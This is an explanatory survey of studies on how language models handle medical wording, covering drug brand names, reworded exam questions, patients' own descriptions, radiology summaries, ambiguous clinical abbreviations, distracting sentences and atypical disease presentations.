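Drug names suit this test well because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same substance. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) created a dataset called RABBITS by replacing generic names with brand names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions.

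The team started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US government ontology of drug names, and removed brand names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". Software then made the replacements, and two physicians who read the results found many that no longer made sense. Some brands were veterinary products, and others were skin creams that had replaced intravenous drugs. A combination pill could end up with the name of only one of its ingredients, and a hormone such as insulin could get a brand name where the question meant the hormone made by the patient's body.

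After further filtering aided by two language models, one of the physicians chose a single brand for each of 525 generic drugs. The software repeated the replacements, and both physicians removed any question that was still ambiguous or inconsistent. That left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

Gallifant and colleagues tested 23 models in June 2024. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average, and they report a range of 1% to 10%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the two question sets.

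| Model | Original names | Brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.3% | 96.9% | −0.4 |

GPT-4o's drop amounts to 21 fewer correct answers out of 726. The study reports only accuracy, so the number of answers that changed could be much larger.

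Some results for the commercial models are hard to believe. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o on the original questions, though it was an older and weaker model. The team also ran the commercial models on their default settings, which may have added randomness. The results for open models are more consistent, and every open model with at least 7 billion parameters did worse with brand names.

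Lower exposure to brand names may explain part of the drop. The median generic name appears 136,682 times in Dolma and the median brand name 698 times. But failure to match brand names to generic names can't be the main reason in the larger models. The larger open models and the commercial ones got more than 97% right when Gallifant and colleagues tested that matching with multiple-choice questions.

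The team attributes the drop in accuracy to models having memorized test questions during pretraining. They searched Dolma for runs of eight words from each question and found matches for 99.2% of the MedQA test questions and 34.1% of those from MedMCQA. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run of eight words can be a stock phrase that appears in thousands of exam questions. Accuracy also fell more on MedMCQA, the set with less overlap. Gallifant and colleagues suggest this is because more of MedQA had leaked, presumably since a model can still answer a memorized question correctly after one name has changed. They point to OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma, whose accuracy fell by 3 points on MedMCQA and not at all on MedQA. But OLMo scored 31% on MedQA, where guessing would give 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose and had evidently not memorized the answers.

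The results for fine-tuned models fit the memorization theory better. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 60% to 53% with brand names. The score of a fine-tuned version, then near the top of a public medical leaderboard, fell from 85% to 70%. Fine-tuning had raised the score by 25 points on the original wording but only 17 with brand names, as we would expect if some of the gain came from learning the test's phrasing.

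### Knowing a name and using it

A study of cancer drugs found a similar gap between matching names and using them. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on names from HemOnc, an ontology of cancer treatments. GPT-4o matched brand names with 97.4% accuracy and generic names with 94.7%.

The models were less consistent when a task merely used the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to associate brand names with effectiveness (odds ratio 1.43, or 43% higher odds) and with having no side effects (odds ratio 1.76). When diagnosing immune-related side effects in 2,438 cases, some models were more consistent across the two kinds of name than others.

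These results distinguish knowing that two names refer to the same drug from applying that knowledge when a question doesn't ask for it. Asking for a brand's generic name prompts the model to link the two, but a patient case that mentions only the brand does not, so the answer may depend more on the text that usually surrounds the brand name. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but neither study looked inside the models to confirm it.

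The cancer study also shows why consistency alone is a poor goal. In 1,000 invented cases that tested for dangerous drug interactions, the models did no worse with one kind of name than with the other, but they all got fewer than 26% of the cases right.

### Ten ways to reword a question

In May 2026, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, tested a wider range of rewordings and measured flips directly. They took 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a set of questions about diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each question in ten ways:

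- expanding abbreviations, or introducing them
- turning clinical terms into everyday language, or the reverse
- reordering the sentence, or changing active voice to passive
- asking the question in a different form
- changing the style of documentation or the layout
- cutting redundant words

The instructions required GPT-4o-mini to keep every clinical fact unchanged, including numbers, doses, negations, timing and severity. The answer choices stayed the same.

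The difficult part was checking that the rewordings kept the original meaning. A common method represents two sentences as lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, but it can give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". Alkaeed and colleagues instead used models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. At least two of three such models had to give a probability of at least 0.85 that the rewording followed from the original question, and also that the original followed from the rewording. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these, and the clinician rechecked those the language models had rejected. This left 1,761 rewordings, about nine per question.

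The team ran 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, seven of them general-purpose and nine with medical training. They counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, which removed any randomness. On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the question set.

At least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 15% to 37% of questions. The MedQA results for five of the models show how these measures relate to accuracy.

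| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Flip rate | Questions where correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B Biomedical | 72% | about 15% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 29% | 11% | 15% |

The most accurate model was also the one whose correctness depended most on wording. The smallest model looks most reliable in the last column, but mainly because it got many questions wrong however they were phrased.

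Flips seem to cluster on particular questions. On DiagnosisQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 80% and a flip rate of 7%. If every rewording had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, about 47% of the questions it first got right, or 38% of all questions, would have at least one flip. Correctness actually changed on 20% of questions. The model was probably stable on most questions and nearly evenly split between answers on a minority.

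The model's stated confidence would be little help in finding that minority. Across the models, rewording changed the probability of the chosen answer by an average of only 4 to 9 points, and these shifts had little connection with how often answers changed.

The type of rewording mattered too. Among the most disruptive types were changing the form of the question and putting clinical terms into everyday language, especially on MedQA for the latter. Expanding or introducing abbreviations had less effect, but the abbreviations in exam questions are mostly standard, unlike "HKS" or "AVSS", so this result may not apply to hospital shorthand. Everyday language may also be less precise, so some of the changed answers could reflect small losses of meaning that the checks missed. A single clinician did all the human checking.

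Medical training had no consistent effect on stability. Only one of 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart showed a statistically significant difference in flip rate. That difference favored the general model, and with 14 comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

The models in this study are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the team ran them in compressed form, without letting them reason before answering. Compression made some of them less stable. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on DiagnosisQA was 7% when compressed and 3% at full precision. Stronger models that reason at length may well flip less often, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

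### Patients' own words

Patients decide how to describe their symptoms and which facts to mention without medical training. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied both choices in a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial as the largest user study of its kind.

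The researchers and doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain to read a scenario and work out what was wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. A Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026) gives the main results.

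| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

In the trial's best-known example, two participants described the same scenario to GPT-4o, a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain that can quickly kill). Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested they had a migraine and should rest in a dark, quiet room.

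Bean says in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences", but these two descriptions are not equivalent in the sense that Alkaeed and colleagues required. A headache that starts suddenly is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, while a migraine usually builds up more slowly. In the message that got the right advice, printed in The New York Times, the user mentions twice that the pain was sudden. If the other user left this out, GPT-4o was missing one of the most important facts in the case. "Worst ever" is also stronger than "terrible", because someone who has monthly migraines could call each of them terrible.

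GPT-4o was still partly at fault. A stiff neck with a severe headache and sensitivity to light is alarming even without a sudden start, and a doctor would have asked how the pain began. One pair of conversations can't show how much the wording mattered, because GPT-4o might have given different advice if either person had sent the same message again.

The trial's main results don't isolate the effect of wording either. The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% reflects at least four problems: people left out facts, people described facts in their own words, the models gave misleading replies, and people sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. In about 30 conversations that the researchers studied in detail, users often gave incomplete or wrong information. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that user error seemed to account for about half of the mistakes.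 In an NPR report in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Bean said that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model.

Wording alone probably accounts for a fairly small part of the 60-point gap. Even the small models that Alkaeed and colleagues tested changed their answers for at most 17% of rewordings on average, and some of those changes were improvements. The comparison is rough, because those models chose from a list of answers and the people in the trial did not. A better test would take the messages people sent, add the missing facts in the same everyday style, and then rewrite the completed messages in clinical language. Any improvement from adding the facts would show the effect of missing information, and any further improvement from the rewriting would show the effect of wording.

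The people in the trial were also describing invented illnesses, and they might have described their own symptoms more fully. OpenAI told The New York Times, in the article that CNA reprinted, that it has since retired the model in the study. It also said its current models are significantly better at health questions, but it based that claim on internal data.

### When the answer should change

A model can easily achieve a low flip rate by ignoring the wording, for example by answering "B" to every question. Researchers therefore also need the reverse test, in which a similar-looking term changes the meaning and the model's answer should change too.

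In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six models from 2024 and 2025. They built a dictionary of 247 terms from scan reports, each with alternatives that would change a report's meaning, such as "severe" for "mild". A radiologist checked the dictionary. The team then altered the conclusions of 300 reports, making one to 16 substitutions in each version, and asked the models to summarize the original and altered reports for patients. GPT-5 judged whether the summaries reflected the changes.

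GPT-5-mini, which was the most faithful to the unchanged facts, reflected the substitutions fully in about 39% of its summaries, partly in another 43%, and not at all in about 18%. A report could have up to 16 changes, which made it hard to reflect them all, so the miss rates for each kind of term are more informative.

| Kind of term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
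| Certainty, such as "cannot exclude" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "mild" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease names | 8.1% | 11.7% |

In one report, the team changed the description of swelling in the lymph nodes near the right lung from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", so a patient would not learn that the swelling was severe. Summaries failed to reflect changes to the word "suspicious" especially often, in 24 of 46 cases for GPT-5-mini.

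A missing word in a summary doesn't prove the model misread the report. Summaries leave things out, and a model might drop "mild" from the original as readily as "marked" from the altered version. One of the two prompts told models to avoid "unnecessarily alarming language", which could have led them to soften severe findings. Across the six models, summaries reflected substitutions slightly less often with that prompt than with the other prompt, a one-sentence request, though GPT-5-mini did about equally well with both.

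The scoring is also uncertain. The team counted a miss when a substitution didn't appear in GPT-5's list of differences between the two summaries, so the summarizing model could have been penalized for changes that GPT-5 overlooked or described in other words. As a check, two radiologists rated 105 pairs of reports and summaries. Their agreement with GPT-5 was modest, at 0.55 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but about the same as their agreement with each other, at 0.53.

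Both this study and the one by Alkaeed and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. It had the lowest flip rate of the 16 models on DiagnosisQA, but its summaries reflected changed terms less reliably than those of GPT-5-mini or MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Choosing an answer and writing a summary are different tasks, so these results don't show that its stability came from overlooking details. To find out, researchers would have to put both kinds of substitution into the same questions and report how often each model's answer changed when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

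## Abbreviations and words with several meanings

The rewording tests give a model several ways of writing the same thing. Ambiguous abbreviations pose the reverse problem, because one abbreviation can have several meanings and the reader has to choose between them. People choose wrongly too. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes an incident in which a clinician read "CA", written for cancer, as cardiac arrest. The patient received needless resuscitation and harmful doses of stimulant drugs, and chemotherapy was delayed.

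Clinical text offers many chances for such mistakes. *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (2021) reports that abbreviations make up 30% to 50% of the words in clinical text, compared with under 1% in news and other general text.

### Combining frequency and context

A reader who comes across "PE" can consider how often each meaning occurs in general and how well each one suits the surrounding words. Probability theory combines the two by multiplying them:

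P(meaning | context) ∝ P(context | meaning) × P(meaning)

P(meaning) is the share of all uses of the abbreviation that have that meaning. P(context | meaning) is the probability of the surrounding words if the writer intended that meaning. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the product for each meaning and divide each by the total so the results add up to 100%.

Suppose that in one hospital "PE" means physical examination in 70% of uses, pulmonary embolism in 25% and pulmonary edema in 5%. One note, "CT angiogram positive for PE, started heparin", mentions a scan of the blood vessels and a drug that prevents clots. Another reads only "PE noted, see above". All figures here are invented.

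| Meaning of "PE" | Share of all uses | Probability of the words in the first note | Result | Probability of the words in the second note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 70% | 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.010 | 66.7% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 25% | 0.0200 | 98.1% | 0.012 | 28.6% |
| Pulmonary edema | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.5% | 0.010 | 4.8% |

For the first note, the product for pulmonary embolism is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The product for physical examination is 0.0001 × 0.70 = 0.00007, so embolism is much more likely here despite being less common overall. The words in the second note fit all three meanings about equally, so the results stay close to the overall frequencies.

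Training adjusts a language model to predict text well, and good predictions have to reflect both how common a meaning is and how well it fits, although the model doesn't do this multiplication as a separate step. The frequencies it learns come mostly from web text, so they can be wrong for a hospital. *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to expand the abbreviations in discharge summaries. The model turned "p.a." into "personal assistant" instead of "physician assistant", and "opa" into "office of personnel administration" instead of "oropharyngeal airway", a device that keeps the throat open. Both answers would be reasonable outside medicine. The model may have learned the clinical meanings and given them too little probability, or it may never have learned them.

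The formula also shows how strong the clues must be for a less common meaning to be the better guess. In an example from Aithal and colleagues, 80 of 100 uses of "MS" mean multiple sclerosis, 15 mean mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) and 5 mean morphine sulfate. Mitral stenosis becomes a better guess than multiple sclerosis only if it makes the surrounding words more than 5.3 times as probable (80 ÷ 15). Mention of a new heart murmur would easily do that. In a cardiology clinic, where "MS" probably means mitral stenosis most of the time, a reader might need no other clue.

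### Always choosing the most common meaning

A program can score well on ambiguous abbreviations without using the context. If an abbreviation has one meaning in 95% of uses, a program that always gives that meaning is right 95% of the time but gets every use of the other meaning wrong. The table compares it with a hypothetical program that uses the context and is right 90% of the time on each meaning.

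| Program | Common meaning (95 uses) | Other meaning (5 uses) | Accuracy over all uses | Average of the two meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common meaning | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Reads the context | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first program is more accurate overall, but the second scores 40 points higher when each meaning counts equally. If the other meaning were pulmonary embolism, most doctors would probably prefer the second program, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

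Giving each abbreviation its most frequent meaning is hard to beat in practice because most abbreviations aren't very ambiguous. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* (2016) describes this strategy as a reasonable baseline for biomedical literature, where it is safe for most short forms.

Always choosing an abbreviation's most common meaning can be a strong baseline. In Aithal and colleagues' test, which used 6,299 passages from abstracts of biomedical papers, this method would score about 90%, because the abbreviation had a different meaning in only 613 passages. The researchers ran small models, with roughly 2 to 10 billion parameters, on a laptop-class chip so that no patient data would have to leave a hospital. General-purpose models found the abbreviations 98.8% of the time but expanded only about 65.5% correctly. Passing the abbreviations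 to a medically trained model raised correct expansions to about 81%, still below the baseline.

The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which relies on a list of meanings with counts from the same collection of text, while the models had to write each expansion from scratch. Even so, the baseline shows that a score of 81% is not necessarily evidence that a model uses context.

### The Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory

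The standard test for choosing between meanings is the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), which dates from 2014. A system reads a de-identified snippet from a clinical note and has to give the meaning of the acronym in it. The notes come from several specialties. Jia and colleagues describe the set as covering 75 acronyms with at least two meanings each, with 500 snippets per acronym, or 37,500 in all.

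Aithal and colleagues count 348 meanings across the 75 acronyms and call the dataset highly imbalanced. A meaning that accounts for 1% of an acronym's uses would appear in only about five of its 500 snippets, too few to measure accuracy on it precisely, and errors on it would hardly affect overall accuracy. A CASI score is therefore much more informative when researchers report it separately for each meaning.

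Context can also reveal the answer, so MedLingo includes very little of it. Leaked test answers seem less of a concern for CASI, because Jia and colleagues searched two public training corpora for ten of its sentences and found none, though ten is a small sample.

Systems other than chatbots can do well on CASI. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* (2026) reports 96.1% accuracy for a program that compares an abbreviation's context with its possible meanings. At the same setting, only 60.1% of the strings it marked as abbreviations counted as correct detections. CASI labels only one abbreviation per snippet, so some of the rest may have been real abbreviations.

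### From specialized systems to chatbots

Specialized systems performed well before ChatGPT came out. Rajkomar and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, trained a model with 80 billion parameters on public web text. They used reverse substitution, which replaces a phrase written in full with its abbreviation and keeps the original phrase as the correct answer. The system scored 92.1% to 97.1% on several outside test sets. In a comparison with physicians, it scored 97.6% and they scored 88.7%.

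The system could use one abbreviation to interpret another. It expanded "pt" as "physical therapy" when "lbp" (low back pain) appeared nearby, and "nr, nr" in a heart examination as "normal rate, normal rhythm".

In 2024, Kugic and colleagues tested general chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models) on acronyms in English, German and Portuguese clinical text, without giving them worked examples. The English acronyms came from CASI.

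Le and colleagues (2025) tested the Llama 3 family on a test set that Rajkomar and colleagues had built from hospital discharge summaries, but their results look much worse than the earlier team's. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, correctly expanded 18.8% of the abbreviations, and the 70-billion-parameter model 60.8%. The larger model detected about 90.5% of the abbreviations, so it correctly expanded roughly two-thirds of those it detected.

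Strict scoring makes these figures too low. An expansion counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, so "deep vein thrombosis" was marked wrong because the key had "deep venous thrombosis". A looser rule that allowed small spelling differences added at most 4 points, but it still rejected "dead" for "deceased" and "angiography" for "angiogram". Some errors were real, though. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model expanded "vma" as "visual motor assessment" instead of vanillylmandelic acid, a chemical that doctors measure to look for certain tumors.

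None of these tests included the leading models of 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% on MedLingo in 2024, which suggests that newer models would do far better than Llama 3. But most MedLingo questions test whether a model knows what a term means, not whether it can choose between two meanings it knows. A good test of that skill would use equal numbers of notes for each meaning.

### When the words are clear and the record is not

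A note can be ambiguous even if every word in it has one meaning. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a reader who sees "fever" in a note must work out whether the writer is affirming, denying or only suspecting it, whether it is past or present, and who had it. "Mother had fever during pregnancy" mentions a fever, but the patient may never have had one.

In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (August 2026), Matheson, Castillo and colleagues measured how models handle this broader kind of ambiguity. They used questions from a national heart registry, a database to which hospitals submit standardized facts about each patient. Trained staff called abstractors normally find these facts in the patient's records. In the main part of the study, a language model answered 232 registry questions about 25 patients, giving 4,214 question-patient pairs.

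Before seeing any of the model's answers, two certified abstractors answered the questions independently and then agreed on a reference answer for each. They also sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | What the questions ask for | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
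| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient received a drug or had a particular event | 62 | 96.1% |
| Binary clinical presence | Whether the patient has a condition such as diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | Facts to copy from the record, such as a date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or physiologic | Numbers such as a hemoglobin level | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Judgments that draw on several sources | 22 | 76.6% |
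| Event timing | The right date or time when documents may conflict | 4 | 62.0% |

The worst results have little to do with word meaning. The model gave the right arrival time for only 20% of patients. The term is clear, but the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the admitting nurse may each have recorded a different time. The model gave the right reason for the visit to the catheterization laboratory for 12%. Answering that question requires combining symptoms, heart tracings and blood tests, then choosing from a list of codes. Matheson and colleagues distinguish between ambiguity in the documents, which may contradict each other, and ambiguity in the question, which may allow several defensible answers.

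The drop to 62% depends heavily on the question about arrival time, which scored 20%. The other three timing questions scored 60%, 80% and 88%. Their average is 76%, almost the same as for clinical interpretation, and the study found no significant difference between the timing and clinical interpretation categories. The amount of text may also have contributed to the drop. For most questions the model received only selected documents, but for arrival, discharge and procedure start times it received the patient's whole record.

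On the other hand, the study may understate how much harder the ambiguous questions are. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the more complex questions and an older, smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for the simpler ones, so using a single model for both might have shown a steeper decline.

The abstractors agreed with each other on about 98% of questions, while the model matched their final answers on 89.6%. If the final answer was usually one of their two answers when they disagreed, each abstractor matched it about 99% of the time. But the study didn't record agreement for each category, and the easy questions could have raised the average agreement.

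An agreement rate of 98% leaves about 84 disagreements. Even if all of them fell in the two hardest categories, which together had about 640 answers, the abstractors would have agreed on 87% of those answers, compared with about 74% accuracy for the model. The timing questions alone had only 100 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on most of them and still agreed on 98% overall.

The model's instructions were to decline to answer when it wasn't confident. It declined on 0.2% of questions in the easiest category and 4.9% in the hardest, far less often than it was wrong. Independent researchers should repeat the study with more patients, particularly since all four lead authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the company that ran it and employed the abstractors.

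### Medical words that don't matter

A related problem is that a medical word in a note may be used figuratively or refer to someone other than the patient. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, tested this by adding one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. GPT-4o wrote each sentence using a medical term from one of the wrong answer choices. Some sentences used the term in a nonmedical sense, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". Others used the medical sense but applied it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

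In one question about a boy with a urinary infection, the added sentence said that the patient joked that a mystery novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a crucial hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, though it noted that such a virus doesn't usually cause urinary infections. In another question, about a drowsy man, the added sentence said that his aunt had a friend who carried candy for low blood sugar, and GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

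Across the models, accuracy fell by between 2.2% and 17.8% with nonmedical uses and by between 1.3% and 17.9% with remarks about bystanders. General-purpose open models lost an average of 10.9% and 10.6%, respectively, and proprietary models lost 3.8% and 3.7%. The reasoning models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most resistant. Instructing models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

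The same group found slightly larger drops on questions for neurosurgeons preparing for their board exams. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 2,904 text-only questions, using only the nonmedical kind of distraction. Accuracy fell for every model, by 5.6% to 20.4% among general-purpose open models and 1.4% to 6.7% among proprietary ones. Six models passed on the original questions, and one of them failed when the distractions were added. Models with higher original scores tended to lose less.

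The models seem to interpret these remarks correctly and then use them as evidence anyway. Remarks about bystanders, in which the medical word has its usual meaning, hurt performance about as much as remarks that used a medical word in another sense, such as "Cancer" the zodiac sign. GPT-4o also recognized that the DNA remark was a joke. Choosing the wrong meaning is therefore probably not the main cause of the errors.

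Newer experiments support this explanation. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine open models on the distractions from Vishwanath and colleagues and on a new, harder set. For the harder set, another model wrote up to 24 sentences of each kind for every question, and the researchers kept the one that pulled that model most strongly toward a wrong answer. These are accuracy figures for five of the nine models.

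| Model | Original questions | Earlier distractions | Harder distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B, trained for medicine | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

Hong and colleagues chose the worst sentence they could find, so the last column shows how badly a model can be misled, and ordinary notes should mislead models much less. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the questions and agreed that none of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

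The added sentences pulled models toward particular answers, both wrong and right. When a sentence was written to suggest a particular wrong answer, models chose that answer 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without the sentence, which general distraction wouldn't explain. In four models, average accuracy was 40.8% when the sentence pointed to a wrong answer and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. When the researchers stopped the models from using the sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both cases.

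A model can identify a distraction and still be misled by it. One question included the added sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers". Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning described the parrot as a red herring, but then used it as a clue to reach the answer "teardrop cells". The model's internal activity also tended to mark such sentences as out of place. In 78% to 93% of the questions where a distraction turned a right answer into a wrong one, the distraction was the sentence that fitted the rest of the case least well.

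Part of the effect may come from the exam format. Exam writers rarely include a sentence without a reason, so a model that has seen thousands of exam questions could learn to treat every detail as a hint. That strategy would work well on the exam but badly on a ward, where notes are full of family history and small talk. Researchers could test how much the format matters by inserting the same remarks into real notes and asking for a diagnosis without answer choices. Hong and colleagues tested no leading proprietary models, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in those.

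### When only the author knows

Context resolves some ambiguities. The words next to "pt" may show whether it means "patient" or "physical therapy". In "PE noted, see above", a radiologist's report of a clot on the previous page may show that "PE" means "pulmonary embolism". A model that receives only one line of the record can misread an abbreviation that would be easy to interpret with the whole record.

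Other abbreviations are hard only for people outside the specialty. *No BLT* (2026) takes its title from a progress note instruction that means "no bending, lifting or twisting" to a back surgeon but would confuse patients and doctors outside orthopedics. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (2024) notes that specialists usually understand their own shorthand, while everyone else has to infer it. A reader who doesn't know a term can look it up or ask anyone in the specialty.

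But sometimes nothing in the record favors one meaning over another. P(context | meaning) is then the same for every meaning, so the formula returns the overall frequencies. A larger model or a longer search can't improve on that. If "PE noted" were the entire record, the best guess in the invented hospital would be physical examination. That guess would be right about two-thirds of the time, but it would miss every patient for whom the author meant a clot.

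Asking several clinicians to interpret the same note independently would help separate these cases. If they all choose the author's meaning, the context was sufficient, and a model that gets it wrong has made an avoidable mistake. If they disagree, the problem is probably the note. Patterson and colleagues treat agreement between human readers as an upper limit on what a program can achieve. The limit isn't strict, since Rajkomar and colleagues' system outscored physicians, but low agreement is a good reason to doubt a model's confident answer.

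People make some mistakes even when they choose an acronym's meaning from a list. *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* (2024) cites a human score of 96.1% on acronyms in scientific papers, compared with 91.6% to 94.1% for the best programs. Test sets made by reverse substitution could contain some items that no reader can resolve, because the answer key comes from the original wording, even if the remaining text isn't enough to recover it.

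If an abbreviation's meaning isn't clear from the record, the remaining option is to ask the person who wrote it. That might take a minute while the patient is still on the ward. But a registry abstractor working through last year's records may find that the writer has left the hospital, in which case the accurate entry is "unknown".

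## Atypical presentations of common diseases

A clearly worded note can still mislead a model if the patient's disease appears without its usual signs. The model's output then depends on how strongly it counts a missing sign against the disease.

### Weighing a missing sign

One proposed explanation for errors on such patients is that diseases look more typical in writing than in hospitals. Textbooks describe a heart attack by its most recognizable features, and exam writers include enough of those features to make a question fair. A model that learned from many such descriptions might act as if nearly all heart attacks caused chest pain, and so treat the absence of chest pain as stronger evidence against a heart attack than it is.

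The formula that combined frequency and context for abbreviations also shows how large this error could be. Suppose that 5% of a group of patients are having a heart attack, and that 95% of the others have no chest pain. If 33% of heart attacks occur without chest pain, then

P(heart attack | no chest pain) = (0.05 × 0.33) ÷ (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.8%

If a model uses a figure of only 5% for heart attacks that occur without chest pain, the result is 0.3%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 patients. All the figures, including the 33%, are assumptions for illustration.

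| | If 33% of heart attacks lack chest pain | If the model assumes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 500 | 500 |
| Heart attacks without chest pain | 165 | 25 |
| Other patients without chest pain | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Probability of a heart attack, given no chest pain | 1.8% | 0.3% |

A heart attack would not be the most likely diagnosis under either assumption, but doctors test for dangerous conditions even when their probability is low. If a hospital recorded an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) whenever the probability of a heart attack was above 1%, these patients would get one under the first assumption but not the second.

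More evidence would not remove the error. Suppose that, among patients without chest pain, another symptom is ten times as common in those having a heart attack as in the rest. For a patient with that symptom, the probability of a heart attack rises to about 15% using the correct share, but only 2.7% using the model's. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the true share being exactly 33%. If it were 20%, the probability without the extra symptom would be 1.1%, still four times the model's estimate.

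The explanation is plausible, but journals publish case reports largely because the cases are unusual, so the training text could overrepresent some atypical presentations. Medical articles also warn that heart attacks can occur without chest pain. A model could repeat that warning when asked and still fail to apply it to a patient, as seemed to happen with the brand names of drugs.

Shikino and colleagues suggest that training data may represent atypical cases poorly, but they didn't examine the data. To test the idea, researchers could count how often descriptions of heart attacks in a public corpus mention chest pain and compare the result with hospital records. They could also ask models what share of heart attack patients have each symptom. If a model gave accurate shares but still missed the atypical patients, the problem would be in how it applies that information.

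### Twenty-five cases in four grades

In March 2024, Shikino and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 did worse as cases became less typical. They took 25 cases from a special issue of a Japanese medical journal, gave GPT-4 the original Japanese text and asked it to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The issue had come out a week earlier, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have trained on it. Two physicians had graded the cases from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (markedly atypical). The results below come from the study's case-by-case list.

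| Grade | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **All** | **25** | **3 (12%)** | **11 (44%)** |

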